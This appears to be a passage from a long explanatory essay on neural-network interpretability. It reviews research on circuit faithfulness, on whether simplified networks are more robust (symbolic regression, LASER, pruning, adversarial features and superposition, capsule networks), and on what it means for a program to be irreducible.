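For the image classifiers, r is 1, so the guarantee covers one changed photograph out of 50. It does not cover accuracy on unfamiliar images. It is also slightly weaker than the paper's theorem suggests, because the proof shows that the neuron keeps its majority but not that it keeps the 95% needed to enter the circuit. A new search could still leave the neuron out as undecided. For language tasks, the guarantee can cover many more changes, up to 59 in one case, because the method deleted 99% of the prompts before each search, leaving an average of one out of 100.

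The main results come from separate experiments. The researchers kept a class's circuit, set every other neuron at the chosen layers to zero, and measured how often the network recognised images of that class. For ImageNet, they reused the photographs they had used to find the circuit, but the images in the other sets were new. The table gives the accuracy for the ResNet-101 network.

| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
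|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| OOD-CV (new poses, settings and weather) | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-C (blurred images) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Anani and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 56% with up to 41% fewer neurons, but the two figures come from different sets of images. The 56% is a relative gain on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.94 and the certified circuit was only 15% smaller than the ordinary one. The 41% reduction is from other sets, including the blurred images, where accuracy rose by 28%.

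These scores don't show that the circuits describe the network faithfully. On ImageNet-A, the full network classifies 7% of the images correctly, and the certified circuit 94%. Both can be right on at most 7% of the images and both wrong on at most 6%, so they agree on at most 13%. The ordinary circuit is less accurate, but it could agree with the network on up to 47%.

The scores also don't show that the circuits are good classifiers, because each was tested only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 1.00. Removing the neurons that support other answers could therefore raise the score without making the network better at recognising crocodiles. Ruling this out would require testing the circuit on images of other things and counting how often it classifies them as crocodiles.

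Another test gives better evidence that the certified circuits are stable. When the team searched for each circuit again using unfamiliar images of the same class, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with their earlier versions than the ordinary circuits did. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of unusual objects, where results varied widely for both kinds.

### One task or several

If a circuit describes how a model does a task, it should still work when the wording or the difficulty changes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with 32 variants of four tasks in three language models. For example, one variant had three people in a sentence instead of two, and another had a passive sentence instead of an active one. They found a circuit for each variant and tried it on the others.

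They measured faithfulness with the formula

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the average gap between the scores of the correct answer and a particular wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else replaced by activations from an altered prompt, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly, on average, as the full model does.

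Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 had circuits that worked in only one direction, and 7 had circuits that failed in both. A circuit failed if it scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise, so some failures were mild, but others were large. In one task, a prompt lists objects in boxes and Qwen2.5-7B has to predict what a given box contains. The circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for repeated sequences worked in both directions for all nine pairs.

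Good scores on a mixed set of examples can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues combined the box task with simple addition and searched for a single circuit for both. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while the separate circuits scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of these two, sharing 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both.

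The researchers therefore propose grouping examples that seem to rely on the same connections before starting the search. This completely separated examples of different tasks, and mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs whose circuits had failed in both directions. The circuits found for these groups were clearly specialised in four of the seven cases, compared with two with random grouping. For the remaining pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

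### Different circuits for the same examples

Even on a fixed set of examples, more than one circuit can do the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could do the names task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289, out of about 32,500. Both always ranked the correct name above the wrong one. They shared only 96 connections, while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

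The team then found 20 good circuits, and the part common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. One circuit had only three connections, and the search still found good alternatives whichever of the three it had to leave out. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid accounts of a task and shouldn't be called the mechanism behind it.

However, circuits with different connections may still share a mechanism. In a transformer, a component can affect a later one directly or through others in between. Two circuits might both work out which name is repeated but pass the result along separate routes, so they would follow the same steps while sharing few connections. Similarly, the clock and pizza networks may be two versions of one algorithm for addition. Swapping experiments could test whether two circuits share a mechanism. If copying the same variable from one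 prompt to another changes both circuits' answers in the same way, they probably share a mechanism at that level of detail.

The circuits may also not work side by side in the intact model. When the researchers removed only the first circuit, the model gave the correct name the higher probability just 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The second circuit works when nearly everything else is switched off, so part of its success may therefore come from what the search switched off. The search selected circuits whose removal damages performance, which partly explains the failure. A useful control would be to run the same search on a model with random weights. If it also found circuits that do the task, the choice of connections would be supplying some of the computation, as Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps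 did.

### How a faithfulness score can favour the worse circuit

Choosing among many circuits requires a score, and an average can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the full model gives the correct answer a 4-point lead on each of two prompts, and the model with everything replaced gives no answer a lead.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
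| Circuit A | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Circuit B | 9 | −1 | 4 | 1.0 |

Circuit A is close to the model on both prompts. Circuit B is far from it on both and gives the wrong answer to the second, but its errors cancel, so it gets the higher score. Scores above 1 cause a similar problem. A circuit that scores 1.5 puts the correct answer ahead by a much larger margin than the model does, so it is a worse description than one that scores 0.9, even though it would rank higher. Averaging the absolute difference between the circuit and the model across prompts avoids both problems. Circuit A would then be off by 0.4 points on average and circuit B by 5.

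The score also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. Rai and colleagues used activations from an altered prompt, which still carry a good deal of information about the sentence. Chen and colleagues used zeros, and they note that circuits found with altered-prompt activations typically fail when zeros are used instead. One circuit can therefore score higher than another under one rule and lower under the other. Anani and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that common faithfulness scores are sensitive to such choices. A ranking of circuits is more convincing if it holds under several replacement rules.

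### What a fair test needs

Researchers should choose the inputs and settings before they see the results. Friedman and colleagues defined their unfamiliar strings by simple rules, such as greater depth. Huang and colleagues selected changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy, so their scores may not apply to changes that a user happens to make. However, they tuned their methods only on familiar prompts. Anani and colleagues tried many circuit sizes and reported the best one for each set of images, including the unfamiliar sets. Someone with new images wouldn't know which size to use, so it would be fairer to choose the size using familiar images and then test it once on the unfamiliar ones.

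The test should also include inputs the network gets wrong, because a warning would be most useful there. The main code-completion figures cover only characters that the original network predicted correctly. Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified versions agreed with it less often on the characters it got wrong, both on Java and on the other languages. Huang and colleagues tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a method couldn't score well by always predicting success.

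Equal numbers of errors and correct answers make the task look easier than it would be in practice, though. Suppose a model is right 96% of the time, and a method flags 80% of its errors and 20% of its correct answers. Among 1,000 answers, the method would flag 32 of the 40 errors and 192 of the 960 correct answers, so only one in seven flagged answers would be wrong.

A description of a network's internals should predict its answers better than a simpler rule that ignores those internals. For the bracket networks, one such rule is "the network closes the most recent open bracket". On strings with new patterns, the network is almost always right, so this rule predicts nearly every answer and does better than the four-dimensional version. On deeper strings, the network is right about 75% of the time, so the rule predicts only about 75% of its answers. An internal description has more room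 to improve on the rule there, but it would also have to predict better than a rule based on depth alone, such as "the network is right up to depth 12 and unreliable beyond that".

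## Whether a simplified network is more robust than the original

A faithful description reproduces a network's mistakes. Hobs hoped for something else, a rewritten network that would make fewer of them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A network gives correct answers because its weights reflect some real regularity in the world.
2. A readable representation captures that regularity and leaves out the accidents of training.
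3. The regularity also holds for inputs unlike the training data, and small changes to a few pixels don't affect it.
4. The readable network should therefore generalise further and resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to produce a wrong answer.

Hobs modeled this on the history of astronomy. Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law covers comets, moons and tides.

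But Newton's theory makes slightly different predictions from Kepler's, because it accounts for the planets' pull on one another, which keeps their paths from being exact ellipses. Newton's theory is better because of those differences. An exact rotation only rewrites the network and changes none of its outputs, so it also preserves any quirks the network picked up by accident in training. The second step of the argument therefore fails.

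A simplification can satisfy the second step only if the part it drops did more harm than good on the test inputs. If it corrects b of the network's wrong answers on N test inputs and spoils c of its right ones, accuracy changes by (b − c)/N, which is positive only when b is larger than c. The simplified network also gives a different answer from the original on at least b of those inputs, so it gains accuracy by being less faithful. Deleting stray frequencies from the addition network and using one-hot attention in the bracket network both produced small gains of this kind.

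### Replacing a network with a formula

The best evidence for hobs comes from physics. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained graph networks on simulated particles and then replaced the networks' parts with formulas. In a graph network of this kind, one small network computes a "message" for each pair of particles, and another adds up the messages a particle receives and predicts its acceleration. This design resembles Newtonian mechanics, with messages in the role of forces. They also penalised large messages, so that the network would use only a few of the numbers available in each message.

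In a two-dimensional simulation of particles connected by springs, the messages turned out to be the true forces written along different axes. The team found this with symbolic regression, a search through algebraic expressions that balances accuracy against length. For one coordinate of the message, it returned

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the displacements between two particles and r is their distance. Apart from rounding and the tiny constant, this equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is the spring force measured along an axis about 66 degrees from the x-axis. The messages also matched the true forces closely for gravity, but hardly at all for electric charges when the team used this penalty.

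The team then turned to a problem with no known formula. A halo is a clump of dark matter, and they wanted to predict how much more matter than average surrounds each halo in a simulated universe. The formula they extracted from the network was

δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M), with e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇).

M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and rⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. To test the formula on unfamiliar data, Cranmer and colleagues withheld the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings, trained a new network on the rest, and again extracted a formula, which turned out to have the same form. The table gives the average errors.

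| | Training halos | Withheld dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar halos but much more accurate on unfamiliar ones, where the network's error more than doubled and the formula's rose by 10%.

This is a real gain in robustness, but the formula doesn't describe what the network does with dense halos. The network's average error there is 0.142 and the formula's is 0.0892, so their predictions must differ by at least 0.053 on average. The researchers had also refitted the constants to the training data, so only the formula's general form comes from the network. That form probably explains the gain, because a sum of influences that fade with distance suits gravity, and seven constants can't fit many chance patterns in the data. Cranmer and colleagues connect the result to the success of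 short mathematical laws in physics. They tested one dataset and one kind of unfamiliar input, and the result gives little reason to expect a similar formula for recognising photographs.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Even in physics, a network can predict well without using the law that generated its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested hobs's analogy almost literally by training a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

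They then trained the network a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. If it already used Newton's law to predict orbits, it should have needed few examples to learn this. Its force predictions were poor. The team next trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to look for the law behind its answers in five different samples. They got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

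F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁),

and three of the others didn't include the distance at all. Symbolic regression returns some formula even when no simple one fits, so the individual formulas mean little. But the same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that had direct access to the planets' masses and relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned a collection of rules of thumb that work for particular samples.

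Retraining shows only what a network learns easily, so the transformer could conceivably contain a force law in a form that this test doesn't detect, though it had little need for one. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another because it is so small, so every simulated orbit is an ellipse, and a network could have predicted them all perfectly by continuing ellipses. If the transformer never used Newton's law, no choice of axes could have revealed the law inside it.

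*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues from early 2026, traces part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. After training, the best linear readout of position from these vectors still captured only 86% of the variation. A network that represents position this poorly can't accurately calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

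Liu and colleagues trained new transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. Newton's law needs only two, because for a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

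where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear readout could recover from the networks' activations.

| | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a short memory represented forces, as Newton did, and the one with a long memory represented ellipses, as Kepler did. Showing that the networks also use this information would require swapping experiments.

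The "Keplerian" network made the better predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. A rough calculation shows why noise matters. Their time step was 0.2, in units where a planet at distance 1 moves at speed 1. If each measured coordinate has an error of about 0.01, a velocity calculated from two positions has an error of about 0.01 × √2/0.2 = 0.07 in each direction. Ignoring the effect of gravity on the error, the predicted planet would be 0.7 units out of place after 50 steps. Fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out most of the errors.

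Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in radically unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. Which network is more robust probably depends on the situation. If something knocked a planet off course, the force-based network, which uses only two positions, would need only two new ones to recover, while an ellipse fitted to the whole history would be wrong for some time. But all the training orbits had a sun of the same mass. If the sun were twice as heavy, the force-based network would presumably apply the old force, because two positions wouldn't reveal the difference. A longer history does contain evidence of the sun's mass, although a network trained on a single mass might not use it. So a network can represent forces without representing the general form of Newton's law, which applies to any mass.

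### Deleting the small components

Formulas are an extreme kind of simplification. A milder kind uses singular value decomposition to make a weight matrix diagonal, then deletes the smallest diagonal entries. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) applied this method, which they call LASER, to single weight matrices in language models without further training in *The Truth is in There*.

In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, simplifying one feed-forward weight matrix in a late layer raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0%. A typical question asks for someone's mother tongue. Among the questions the model already answered correctly, the share for which it also answered every rewording correctly rose by about 25 percentage points. The model therefore became more robust in the ordinary sense of being less sensitive to phrasing.

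The improvement came mainly on facts that were rare in the training text. When the original model got these wrong, it often answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". When the researchers kept only the small components instead, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the name of a different language. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the large and small components push the model towards different answers, and that it outputs a common word when they conflict. On this account, the small components were harmful, which would explain why deleting them improved accuracy.

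The result held fairly widely. Across eight datasets and three models, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.1 points in the other. But the gains were often small, and in six cases the loss got worse, so the model was right more often but gave correct answers less probability on average. GPT-J also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token, rose from 4.8 to as much as 5.0.

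The researchers had also chosen which table to cut, and by how much, by trying many options on a fifth of each dataset and keeping the most accurate. They measured the gains on the other four fifths, so the gains aren't simply luck. But choosing the cut required correct answers from outside the model. Cuts to early feed-forward layers made GPT-J worse, and the rotated table itself doesn't show whether its small entries hold noise or knowledge.

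Deleting small weights throughout a network has a different effect. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) gradually set the smallest weights of image classifiers to zero during training, which is called pruning. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%.

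Pruning damaged performance on some images more than others. For about 10% of the test images, the most common answer among the heavily pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the ordinary ones. These images were already hard, and an ordinary network classified only 40% of a sample of them correctly. People who looked at such images said that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. They also found that more of them had several objects or an inadequate label, so some of the changed answers were for images with no clear right answer.

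The pruned networks fell further behind the originals on unfamiliar images. Relative to the original networks, the most heavily pruned ones lost about 5% of accuracy on ordinary images, 8% on images with altered brightness, and 40% on images with a kind of grain called shot noise. The gap also widened on ImageNet-A, the photographs chosen to fool classifiers. Hooker and colleagues infer that much of a network's apparently spare capacity helps it with unusual images. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers did less harm than pruning. It significantly changed the relative accuracy of 119 classes, compared with 637 for the heaviest pruning.

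This is evidence against the idea that the small parts of a network are mostly accidents of training. It tests readable simplifications only indirectly, because Hooker and colleagues pruned by size alone and trained the pruned networks separately instead of simplifying finished ones. Their result seems to contradict that of Sharma and colleagues, who found that rare facts benefited most. The results probably differ because Sharma and colleagues used labelled examples to find a harmful part and deleted only that, while pruning removes small weights throughout the network, including those that rare cases depend on.

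### Adversarial examples as useful features

Whether simplification could protect a network from adversarial examples depends on what causes them.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. They define a feature f as any function of the image x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image.

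Suppose an image classifier can use two features. A visible loop has strength +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of images. A faint texture has strength +0.1 or −0.1 and matches the label on 95%. An attacker can change either strength by 0.2, which hardly affects the loop but can reverse the texture's sign. Training for accuracy favours the texture because it is right more often, and might produce the score "loop + 20 × texture". The table compares this classifier with one that uses only the loop.

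| | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loop + 20 × texture | 95% | 0% |
| Loop only | 90% | 90% |

Dropping the texture feature makes the classifier robust but lowers its accuracy on ordinary images by five percentage points. The simplified classifier, which uses only the loop feature, is a poor description of the original. If the two features err independently, the two classifiers disagree on 14% of ordinary images. The simplified one also doesn't predict that the original fails completely under attack.

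To show that real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person. For each image, they chose a new label at random, altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it that label, and relabelled it to match. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on these images. It reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images from CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The imperceptible changes must therefore have carried information that a network can use to recognise real objects, such as cats.

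A little visible information could have leaked into the random version, because the alterations might make a picture very slightly more cat-like. Another version always gave each class the same wrong label. If dogs are always labeled "cat", relying on a dog's visible features would lead the network to misclassify real test images of dogs. Accuracy on real test images was still 43.7%.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that kept mainly the robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a substantially more robust network. This resembles what hobs wanted, which was to gain robustness by removing part of what a network would otherwise use. But to decide which features to keep, the researchers needed a network that was already robust. They had obtained it by adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it to answer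 correctly anyway. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that networks trained without the non-robust features were less accurate on natural images.

This account creates a conflict for interpretability, because if a network relies on patterns that people can't see, a description that leaves them out to be readable will be unfaithful. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models use such patterns, no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people. They expect that robust, interpretable networks will have to be trained that way from the start.

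### Adversarial examples as interference

A rival account blames the way networks store features. As in the pentagon example, reading one feature in superposition also picks up traces of the others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length 1, the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

The second term is interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that interference usually stays small because few features are active at once, but that an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data.

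For example, suppose that 200 other features overlap with feature j, half of them with a cosine of 0.1 and half with −0.1. A natural image that activates five of them at strength 1 typically produces interference of about 0.2, because the positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. An attacker can instead activate all 100 features that have positive overlaps, each at a strength of only 0.1. This adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as if feature j were fully present. Each feature changes only slightly, and the combination has no meaning to a person, which would explain why adversarial changes look like noise.

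The activation vector still has to move at least as far as it would if feature j had really appeared, since a reading along one direction can't change by more than the vector does. So the account also depends on small changes in the pixels producing many slight changes in features that add up.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the connection in three experiments, with toy models and with ResNet18, a standard image classifier. It concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. This is compatible with the results of Ilyas and colleagues, who also allow for other causes and cite adversarial examples constructed by Nakkiran that don't exploit useful features and don't help to train a good classifier. The results from the mislabelled training set are harder to explain by interference alone. If the attacks had exploited only accidental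 overlaps in one network, a second network would be unlikely to learn from them what real cats look like, unless separately trained networks tend to overlap the same features.

A rotation doesn't help under either account, since it leaves the interference unchanged. Deleting features might help more if interference is the cause. If only 50 of the 200 overlapping features matter for a task, and half of those 50 again have positive overlaps, removing the other 150 would cut the attacker's largest effect from 1 to 0.25 at the same attack strength. Removing them might reduce accuracy on that task only slightly, whereas removing a useful but fragile feature always loses some information.

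### Capsule networks

In the discussion of Baker's method, hobs thought the best one could do was something like a capsule network, which hobs described as many small rotations distributed throughout the circuit. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced a well-known version in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). A capsule is a small group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, tilt and stroke thickness, together called the pose.

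Each capsule for a part multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the pose of the whole. In a 9, the loop and the stroke each have a position and tilt that imply a position and tilt for the digit. If the two predictions agree, a procedure called routing strengthens the connections from both parts to the capsule for 9. The connections stay weak if, for example, the loop implies an upright digit and the stroke implies one that leans heavily. The matrices in this network turn 8 numbers into 16 and can stretch as well as rotate, so they are not rotations in Baker's sense. They are also part of a new network's architecture, whereas Baker wanted to rewrite an existing network.

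The first results seemed to support hobs. Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network on digits that they had only shifted around the image, then tested it on digits that had also been rotated, stretched or slanted. It classified 79% of these correctly, compared with 66% for a convolutional network, the standard design for images. Both networks had scored about 99.2% on shifted digits.

Gu, Tresp and Hu repeated the comparison in more detail in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021). A capsule network differs from an ordinary one in several ways, including its training objective and an extra task of redrawing the input digit. They tested the effect of each difference on how well the network handled distorted digits and overlapping digits, and on whether its vectors represented meaningful properties. Some of the differences improved robustness, but the learned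 pose matrices and the routing could reduce it. A simple convolutional network with only the helpful components was more robust than the capsule network. The advantage that Sabour and colleagues had measured therefore didn't depend on the built-in transformations, the part that resembled Baker's rotations.

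## What it means for a program to be irreducible

Hobs offered capsule networks as a fallback, because hobs doubted that a trained circuit would have a simple description at all. The reasoning has three steps:

1. To do its task, the circuit has to simulate a complex nonlinear system, such as the part of the world that its images or texts come from.
2. A complex nonlinear system has no simple description in terms of vectors.
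3. So the circuit has no such description either.

Hobs added that a simple description of a circuit that understands pictures or language would amount to a simple vector representation of all the common-sense reasoning about them, and doubted that such a representation exists.

Nonlinearity can't be the only obstacle to a simple description. The modular-addition networks multiply coordinates, which is nonlinear, yet a few circles and some trigonometry describe them well. The argument also depends on the claim that "some programs are irreducible". A program might be irreducible because it has no shorter description, because there is no quicker way to get its result, or in at least two other senses.

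### No shorter description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string prints it.

Counting shows that most strings are incompressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1 programs that are at least ten bits shorter. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

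Yet we generally can't prove that a particular long string is incompressible. Suppose someone had a proof that some string has no program shorter than a billion bits. We could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it finds a proof that some string has no program that short, and then prints that string. This program needs only a proof checker and the number one billion, which might take a million bits altogether. So the string has a program shorter than a billion bits, and the proof's conclusion is false. A reliable proof system therefore can't prove that any particular string's complexity is above a certain limit. Quanta Magazine's *New Proofs Probe the Limits of Mathematical Truth* (2025) traces such limits to Kurt Gödel, who showed in the 1930s that mathematics contains statements nobody can prove or disprove.

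Finding one short program that outputs a string therefore proves that the string is compressible, but failing to find one, even after many attempts, does not prove that it is incompressible.

The counting argument applies to weights chosen at random, not to weights produced by training. The training data for Nanda and colleagues' addition network come from a one-line formula, so a training script of a few thousand characters, including the random seed, would reproduce the network's roughly 200,000 weights, provided the computer's arithmetic is repeatable. The script is a very short description of the weights, but it doesn't explain how the network adds. A digit network trained on MNIST has no such short description, because the script would have to include the 60,000 training images, which take up about 47 million bytes before compression, while the 89,400 weights take up only about 360,000.

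Kolmogorov complexity also concerns exact reproduction. A recording of a simple tune with random hiss has no short exact description because the hiss is incompressible, even though the tune itself has one. A network's weights might likewise contain a simple procedure and a lot of noise.

### No quicker way to the result

Stephen Wolfram called processes without a shortcut computationally irreducible. As Israeli and Goldenfeld recount in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, he suggested that such processes are why complex systems in nature are so hard to model.

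His standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with the value 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns one output bit to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule is named after the number its eight bits form in binary.

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
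|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its neighbours is 1. If ⊕ stands for "exactly one of the two", cell i becomes xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ₊₁. After two steps it is

(xᵢ₋₂ ⊕ xᵢ) ⊕ (xᵢ ⊕ xᵢ₊₂) = xᵢ₋₂ ⊕ xᵢ₊₂,

because the two copies of xᵢ cancel. In the same way, four steps combine the cells at distance 4, and eight steps combine those at distance 8. A million is the sum of seven powers of two (524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64), so seven jumps cover a million steps. A cell's value then depends on just 128 cells of the starting row. Going step by step would mean computing about 500 billion intermediate cells.

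In Rule 30, cell i becomes xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ (xᵢ or xᵢ₊₁), where "or" gives 1 if at least one of the two is 1. The "or" prevents the terms from cancelling, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut. If the starting row has a single 1, the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and then looks random. *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2021) notes that the software Mathematica used Rule 30 to generate pseudorandom numbers.

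But Rule 30 has a very short description. The eight bits in the table and a starting row with a single 1 determine every later row, so the first million rows together have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity. A printed list of a million random bits, by contrast, has no short description, but looking up any entry takes one step.

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 lacks a shortcut. Wolfram has offered a prize for settling whether the centre column eventually repeats. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column ever becomes constant if the starting row has at least one 1 but only finitely many. In Rule 90, by contrast, a starting row with a 1 on each side of the centre keeps the centre at 0 forever, because the two halves stay mirror images. The paper is a single-author preprint, and software has checked only parts of its argument. It doesn't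 settle whether a Rule 30 column could end up alternating between 0 and 1.

Even a proof that the centre column never repeats wouldn't rule out a shortcut. A sequence with a 1 at every square number and 0 elsewhere never repeats, but we know its millionth entry is 1 because a million is 1,000². Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) propose a formal definition of irreducibility, based on the idea that a process can't reach its nth result without going through the earlier ones. They prove that if a process meets this definition, no method can compute its nth state faster than simulation.

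### No finite linear form

Hobs's phrase "simple vector representation" suggests another meaning. Perhaps no finite list of numbers can represent the system in such a way that each quantity changes at a rate given by a fixed weighted sum of the others. An idea due to the mathematician Bernard Koopman shows how a nonlinear system can sometimes take this form. Suppose two quantities change at the rates

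x′ = ax

y′ = b(y − x²).

The x² makes the system nonlinear. Now add z = x² as a third quantity. Its rate of change is z′ = 2x · x′ = 2az, so the system becomes

x′ = ax, y′ = by − bz, z′ = 2az.

Every rate is now a weighted sum of x, y and z, so a fixed 3 × 3 table describes the system exactly. With a = −1 and b = −4, the combination u = y − 2z changes independently of the rest, at the rate u′ = −4u. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, we can calculate y at time 1 directly. At that time, z = e⁻² = 0.135 and u = −2e⁻⁴ = −0.037, so y = u + 2z = 0.234.

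No rotation of x and y could do this, because the new coordinate is a nonlinear function of an old one. In a network, one layer could compute an approximate square, and the rest of the calculation would then be linear.

Adding coordinates doesn't always end. For x′ = x − x³, adding x³ as a coordinate requires adding x⁵, since (x³)′ = 3x³ − 3x⁵, and x⁵ requires x⁷, and so on. In general, Koopman's approach gives a linear system with infinitely many coordinates. But when one set of coordinates fails, another may still work. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, point out that w = 1/x² − 1 satisfies w′ = −2w in this system. This single coordinate is enough for all positive x, or for all negative x, but it is undefined at x = 0.

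They also prove that no finite set of continuous coordinates can make the system linear on the whole line while keeping all states distinct. The system has three resting states, −1, 0 and 1. Positive starting values move towards 1, and negative ones towards −1. In a linear system, if a series of starting points all lead to the same resting state, the point they converge on leads there too. Here, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on all lead to 1, but they converge on 0, which stays at 0. A continuous map into a linear system would therefore have to send 0 and 1 to the same point.

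The general theorem concerns the sets of states that trajectories eventually approach, such as a resting state, a repeating cycle or a chaotic attractor. If a connected region contains more than one such set but at most countably many, and each trajectory stays in a closed and bounded part of the region, then no continuous map into a finite-dimensional linear system keeps all states distinct. The theorem applies to the Lorenz equations, a well-known example of chaos.

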